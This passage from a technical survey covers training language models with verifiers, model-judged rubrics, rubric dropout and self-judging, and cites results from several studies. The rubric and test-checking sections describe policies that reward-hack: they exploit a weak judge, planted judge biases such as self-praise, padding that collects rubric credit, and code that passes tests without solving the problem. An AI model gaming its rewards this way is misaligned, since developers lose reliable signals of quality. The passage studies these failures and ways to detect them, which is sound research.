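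Tutoring and long joint projects don't meet the conditions when each turn is scored on its own, because a question or a hint often helps only later. Developers need to score what happens afterwards, using simulated users fitted to real ones and a trial with people before release.

Emotional support, personal advice and moral disputes are the worst candidates for this kind of training. In these conversations, the user's approval is the weakest evidence that a response was good, a mistake can do serious harm, and the consequences mostly happen outside the conversation, where no reward model can score them.

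## Can checkers, written criteria or the model itself replace the preference model?

Training can exploit a preference model because it has to predict people's choices between answers that nobody has compared. Developers have tried three replacements. A verifier checks each answer against a known result or a set of tests. With a rubric, a judge model checks each answer against a written list of criteria, one criterion at a time. In self-judging, the model being trained scores its own answers.

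A verifier comes closest to being a robust reward, but only for problems with a definite right answer. Rubrics can also cover open-ended questions and need no preference comparisons, though they require an accurate judge and a complete list of criteria. Self-judging needs no separate reward model, but training changes the judge along with the policy. With all three, the policy must already produce good answers some of the time.

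### Checking answers against a known result

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) adapted ReST to mathematics and programming in *Beyond Human Data*, calling their version ReST-EM. The policy generates many solutions to each problem, and a program scores each solution 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The program checks mathematics solutions by comparing the final answer with the known one, and code by running tests. The researchers fine-tune on the solutions that scored 1, then repeat the process with samples from the improved policy.

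The "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure from which the researchers derive the method. The distribution that each round of fine-tuning tries to copy is

q(y) = π(y) × r(y) / (average of r)

Here π(y) is the current policy's probability of writing solution y, and r(y) is that solution's score. With scores of 0 and 1, the average of r is the policy's success rate on the problem. If the policy succeeds 20% of the time, each correct solution becomes five times as likely under q, and incorrect ones get probability zero. A policy that copied q perfectly would solve every such training problem after one round, but getting it to solve new problems is harder.

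ReST raises its threshold several times per batch, but any threshold between 0 and 1 keeps the same solutions here, so ReST-EM fine-tunes once per batch. It also leaves human-written solutions out of the training data. In each round, ReST-EM fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original model and uses the latest policy only to generate samples, whereas ReST continues training the latest policy. When compared, the two approaches did about equally well on the kind of programming problems used in training, but restarting from the original model did much better on HumanEval, a different programming test.

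The training sets were MATH, with 7,500 competition problems, and the introductory part of APPS, with 2,342 programming problems. The researchers sampled 32 solutions per problem for MATH and 64 for APPS, and kept at most 10 correct ones per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate. They reported that test accuracy rose by 5.6 to 6.4 points across two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model, in both math and programming. The models and scores are now dated, but the comparisons between versions of the method are still useful.

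The researchers tested whether a single large round could replace several smaller ones. One round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3% on the MATH test, compared with 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. Later rounds sample from a better model, so they can include problems that the original model rarely solved. But the researchers ran each version only once, and in another experiment accuracy fell slightly when they increased the number of problems from 2,000 to 4,000, so a difference of a point or so could be noise.

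The researchers also compared the model's own solutions with human-written ones, using one solution per problem for about 5,000 problems. The model learned more from its own solutions, perhaps because they were closer to what it would already write.

Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with each round. On the MATH test, most of the improvement came in the first round, and on APPS the second round lowered test accuracy. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which would be more severe on APPS because it has about a third as many problems. The checker was the same in both rounds, so extra rounds can lower test accuracy even when the reward is reliable. Developers also need to track accuracy on problems they keep out of training.

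### What a correct final answer leaves unchecked

A program that compares final answers can't detect faulty reasoning that leads to a correct answer. Suppose a policy solves a problem with sound reasoning in 8% of its attempts and reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning in another 2%. The program accepts both, so a fifth of the solutions it keeps are faulty. On a harder problem, where those figures are 1% and 2%, two thirds would be faulty. Further rounds don't correct this, because both kinds of solution get the same score of 1.

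Singh and colleagues saw this happen in preliminary experiments with a technique from the Self-Taught Reasoner, an earlier method. For difficult problems, they showed the model the correct answer and asked for a solution that led to it. This produced many more solutions with the right answer but the wrong reasoning. Giving the model hints is therefore a risky way to get more successes on hard problems.

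Programs that pass a test suite can still fail on inputs the tests don't include, run too slowly or be impossible to maintain. The worst case is code written to pass the tests without solving the problem, because fine-tuning can make a trick more common if it passes the tests on many problems.

Even so, a pass-or-fail check has an advantage over a preference score. It gives wrongly accepted answers the same score as correct ones, so stricter selection can't favour the wrong answers over the correct ones. In the idealised calculation, the ratio of wrongly accepted to correct answers stays fixed however many answers the developers sample or rounds they run. This makes such checks well suited to repeated training, and DeepSeek relied on rule-based rewards of this sort for R1-Zero.

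A checker can replace the preference model only on problems whose answers a program can check, which is a severe restriction. On other tasks, a program can still check single properties of an answer, such as its length or language.

### Scoring answers with a rubric

For open-ended questions, developers can write a list of criteria for each prompt, give each criterion a weight, and have a judge model decide which ones an answer meets. Undesirable properties get negative weights. The reward, between 0 and 1, is

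reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) / (sum of all weights)

This formula treats all weights as positive, so an answer earns points for avoiding an error with a negative weight. For a question about a child's fever, an invented rubric might give 5 points for saying when to see a doctor, 3 for recommending fluids, 2 for explaining how to take a temperature, and −5 for recommending aspirin. An answer that says when to see a doctor, recommends fluids and doesn't mention aspirin earns 5 + 3 + 5 = 13 of 15 points, or 0.87.

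A developer can read a rubric to see what it rewards, but can't see this from a preference model's single score. A rubric reward can still fail if the judge credits criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or if the rubric omits something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI study, measured the two problems separately.

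The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a weak but cheap model, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the same answers against the same rubrics, for evaluation only.

Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They then measured what share of these new credits, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

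| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits rejected by panel, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits rejected by panel, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's reward had levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine, so a more capable policy didn't solve the problem.

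Part of the rise could be random. A weak judge sometimes grades similar answers differently, and these random differences make up a larger share of new credits once the policy stops improving. But the policy trained with the weak judge also got worse on an outside test, HealthBench, which consists of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Its score peaked at step 200, and it had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

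The judges mostly erred by accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, crediting something the answer only implied, or accepting a related statement in place of the required one. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

The difference between the judges looks much smaller on ordinary answers. The researchers also compared them with medical experts, using other rubrics and answers from older GPT-4 models. The weak judge scored 76.3, the strong one 80.2, and the panel members 79.7 to 80.9 on a measure that balances accuracy on met and unmet criteria. A developer who saw only those scores might reasonably choose the cheaper judge.

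Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of a judge's bias more directly by deliberately adding one. They gave a bonus of 0.5 for a chosen feature, such as particular words, a fixed format or praise of the answer itself. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It generally found a feature sooner if good answers already tended to have it. On HealthBench, the starting model scored 42.8. Training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

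The two settings without hacking may just have needed longer training. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rewarded features were rare in those settings, so the policy seldom produced them.

### Why a better judge does not fix an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked whether training with the strong judge had made answers better overall. For the medical questions, the three panel models compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% without it.

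The ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The strong judge had mostly applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric rewarded the wrong mix of qualities. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that an answer could meet by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% was on criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. The reward formula allows penalties, but no criterion in these datasets had a negative weight.

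Suppose an extra sentence has a 30% chance of meeting a criterion and a 20% chance of containing an error that no criterion covers. Adding the sentence can raise the reward but can't lower it, so a policy that optimises the reward will learn to add it. The trained policy's answers did become 2.8 times as long. They met 42.5% of the criteria on what to include, up from 27.6%, but 49.6% of those on what to avoid, down from 51.6%.

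A more accurate judge can't correct an error that none of the criteria cover. Using the strong judge instead of the weak one did cut the fall in overall quality, by more than half in medicine and by about four fifths in science. Even so, the science policy trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model.

The comparison without a rubric was also slanted. The judges were instructed to rate conciseness, pay special attention to false statements, and score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. They were therefore likely to mark down a policy that had learned to write long lists. Human judges might have been more forgiving, but the study has no human comparison of the two policies. The loss of factual correctness is harder to excuse in medical answers.

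Nobody can list every way an answer might mislead, so adding penalties for errors can't cover them all. The separate fact check and length matching that suit summarisation should also help here with self-training by filtering.

### A signal for when to stop

The panel needs three calls to expensive models for every answer it checks. Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a cheaper measure, the self-internalisation gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and calculate how likely the policy would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric:

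gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

If an answer's average log-probability per token is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3, and a typical token is about 26% less likely without the rubric. A gap near zero means the policy now writes much as it would with the rubric.

This works because a model that can see the rubric follows it well. With the criteria in its prompt, even the untrained model scored 0.75 from the panel on medical questions, higher than any trained policy scored without them. The gap therefore measures the policy's progress towards a good target, at least by the rubric's standard.

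In all four main runs, the gap rose and fell with the panel's reward (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of that reward's peak. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no signal to stop early. With the weak judge in medicine, the gap and the panel's reward both peaked at step 250 of 475.

Stopping at the right time improved panel reward only slightly. Across three policy sizes, stopping when the gap peaked gave up at most 0.13% of panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when stopping at the highest training reward. The larger benefits are using less computing time and avoiding a decline like the one on HealthBench.

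The gap can't reveal a bad rubric. With the strong judge, it kept improving to the end of training, even though the panel judged the final medical policy's answers worse when it didn't use the rubric. Developers can use the gap to detect when a policy has stopped learning from the criteria, but they need other evidence that the criteria are worth learning.

### Changing the criteria during training

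Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by randomly dropping a fraction of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They always kept at least three criteria and scored all answers to a prompt on the same ones. A policy that has learned to start every answer with a neat summary then earns credit for good organisation only when that criterion is kept. The method adds one hyperparameter and needs no extra calls to the judge.

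They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, served as a gold judge on two separate tests: HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. These are its scores for the largest model, with the late score averaged over steps 400 to 600:

| | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
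|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About half dropped at each step | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. In science, the score late in training was 7 points higher with dropout than without it, but still 12 points below the dropout run's best. Stopping the run without dropout at its best point would have given a better policy than training with dropout to the end. Dropout is therefore most useful when developers can't tell exactly when to stop. Dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what mattered.

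Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different forms, so dropping one version may leave another in place. A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together. In the main comparisons, it raised the late score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Nearly every result comes from one run, so the evidence is weaker than it might seem from the number of experiments. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, for which Yang and colleagues ran each form of dropout twice at the 50% setting. Ordinary dropout scored 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, compared with 23.2% for training on all criteria. The largest reported gain in medicine, 3 points, comes from the better of those two runs. The gains in science are more convincing because they appeared at all three model sizes.

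All of these experiments used online training. In ReST or RAFT, answers to a prompt may be scored in only one or a few rounds, so random omissions from the rubric have less chance to average out and could mostly add noise. Developers who filter answers might do better to use the full rubric and work on improving it.

### A policy that judges its own answers

Having the model judge its own outputs removes the most outside supervision. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2 70B as both policy and judge. They began with human data, fine-tuning the model on 3,200 prompts with good answers and 1,630 example evaluations. A model wrote the example evaluations, and the researchers kept those whose scores matched human rankings.

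Each round then had four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts.
2. The policy wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The policy scored every answer out of 5, using general criteria such as relevance and clarity. It did this three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference comparison, and the researchers trained the policy on these comparisons with DPO.

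After two such rounds, a GPT-4 judge rated the policy's responses better than a conventionally fine-tuned model's in 62.5% of comparisons and worse in 9.8%. The researchers' own blind evaluation on 50 prompts also favored the policy. The policy also became a slightly better judge, matching human rankings on 78.7% of pairs before the first round and 81.7% after the second.

That last result is the main attraction of the method, since a judge that improves with the policy might never fall behind it. But people wrote the ranked answers in the test, so the result doesn't show that the model became better at judging its own answers, which the next round depends on.

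The average answer also more than doubled in length over the two rounds, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the familiar bias toward longer answers may have contributed to the higher ratings. Gains were small in mathematics and reasoning, where a model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a correct solution. Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking could occur.

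Fine-tuning on only the high-scoring answers, as ReST and RAFT do, didn't help. The improvement came from training on comparisons between good and bad answers. Self-judging may therefore suit preference training better than filtering, though this was one experiment with one model.

### How accurate must self-judging be?

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured how well a model judges the answers it currently writes. They call this self-reward fidelity:

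fidelity = average of (1 − |oracle's score − model's own score|), over answers from the current policy

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The oracle is a stronger judge, GPT-5 in the main experiments. When each score is 0 or 1, fidelity is the share of answers to which the model and the oracle give the same score.

Their main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B to give safe answers. At the start, the oracle approved 89.9% of the model's answers and agreed with 84.8% of its verdicts on them. After three rounds of self-judged training, the approval rate was 92.2%. The researchers then repeated the experiment with altered first-round labels. Correcting some of the model's mistaken verdicts raised approval to as much as 95.6%. When they instead reversed some of its correct verdicts, the improvement shrank and then turned into a decline.

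Bad labels can do harm in two ways. They teach the policy to write worse answers, and because the same model is also the judge, they can make its later verdicts worse too. To separate these effects, the researchers ran a second version of each experiment. Both versions had the same first round, including the wrong labels. In later rounds, one version used the updated model as its judge, while the other kept a frozen copy of the original. The table gives changes in the approval rate, in percentage points:

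| Fidelity of first-round labels | All three rounds, updated judge | After round 1, updated judge | After round 1, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +0.3 | −1.6 | about 0 |
| 76.3% | −6.1 | −7.2 | about 0 |
| 72.1% | −13.3 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

At 72.1%, nearly all of the loss came after the first round, and only when the updated model was the judge. At 17.0%, the wrong labels caused an immediate loss of about 30 points, and a further loss of 49 points followed with the updated judge. Feedback between judge and policy can therefore turn a modest error in one round into a serious failure two rounds later.

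Freezing the judge prevents this feedback and lowers approval only slightly. With the original labels, the policy reached 91.5% approval with a frozen judge and 92.2% with an updated one. For a developer who can't measure fidelity each round, giving up 0.7 points to protect against a collapse seems reasonable.

### Why there is no universal threshold

The level of agreement above which self-judging is safe varies with the model and the task, so about 85% is not a general threshold. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B began with 71.8% fidelity on the same safety task, and its approval rate fell from 88.6% to 45.4% over three rounds when nobody altered the labels. When the researchers corrected some of its verdicts, it stopped improving somewhere between 74.6% and 77.4%, a different range from that of the larger model. On a test of general knowledge, Qwen3-4B began with 89.4% fidelity and raised its accuracy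 from 62.4% to 69.6%.

Raw agreement is also a crude measure of a judge. Since 89.9% of the larger Llama model's first answers were safe, a judge that called every answer safe would have had 89.9% fidelity. That is higher than the model's actual 84.8%, but such a judge would have been useless for training. A developer should check agreement separately on good and bad answers.

The label-flipping experiment may also understate the danger because it reverses labels at random, whereas a model that overrates its own confident mistakes produces errors that all push training in the same direction. Zhu and colleagues also found that changing the mix of training prompts could be enough to make a stable run deteriorate, so fidelity measured on one set of prompts is weak evidence of fidelity on another.

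Developers can estimate fidelity with few outside labels. In tests on one model, estimates from 256 labelled answers typically fell within 2 points of the full result, and 32 labels were enough to tell a healthy run from a failing one. Developers should allow a wider margin, because with 256 randomly chosen answers and true agreement of 80%, sampling error is about 5 points either way. The larger Llama model went from slight improvement to clear decline over a range of less than 9 points.

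Those labels have to come from people or a stronger model, and developers need new ones after each round. Self-judging therefore reduces outside supervision but still requires some. If the judge is frozen, self-judging becomes ordinary training against a fixed reward model, except that the scores come from a language model's own judgement. Developers need to run the same test on the answers that judge scores highest as they would for any other reward model.
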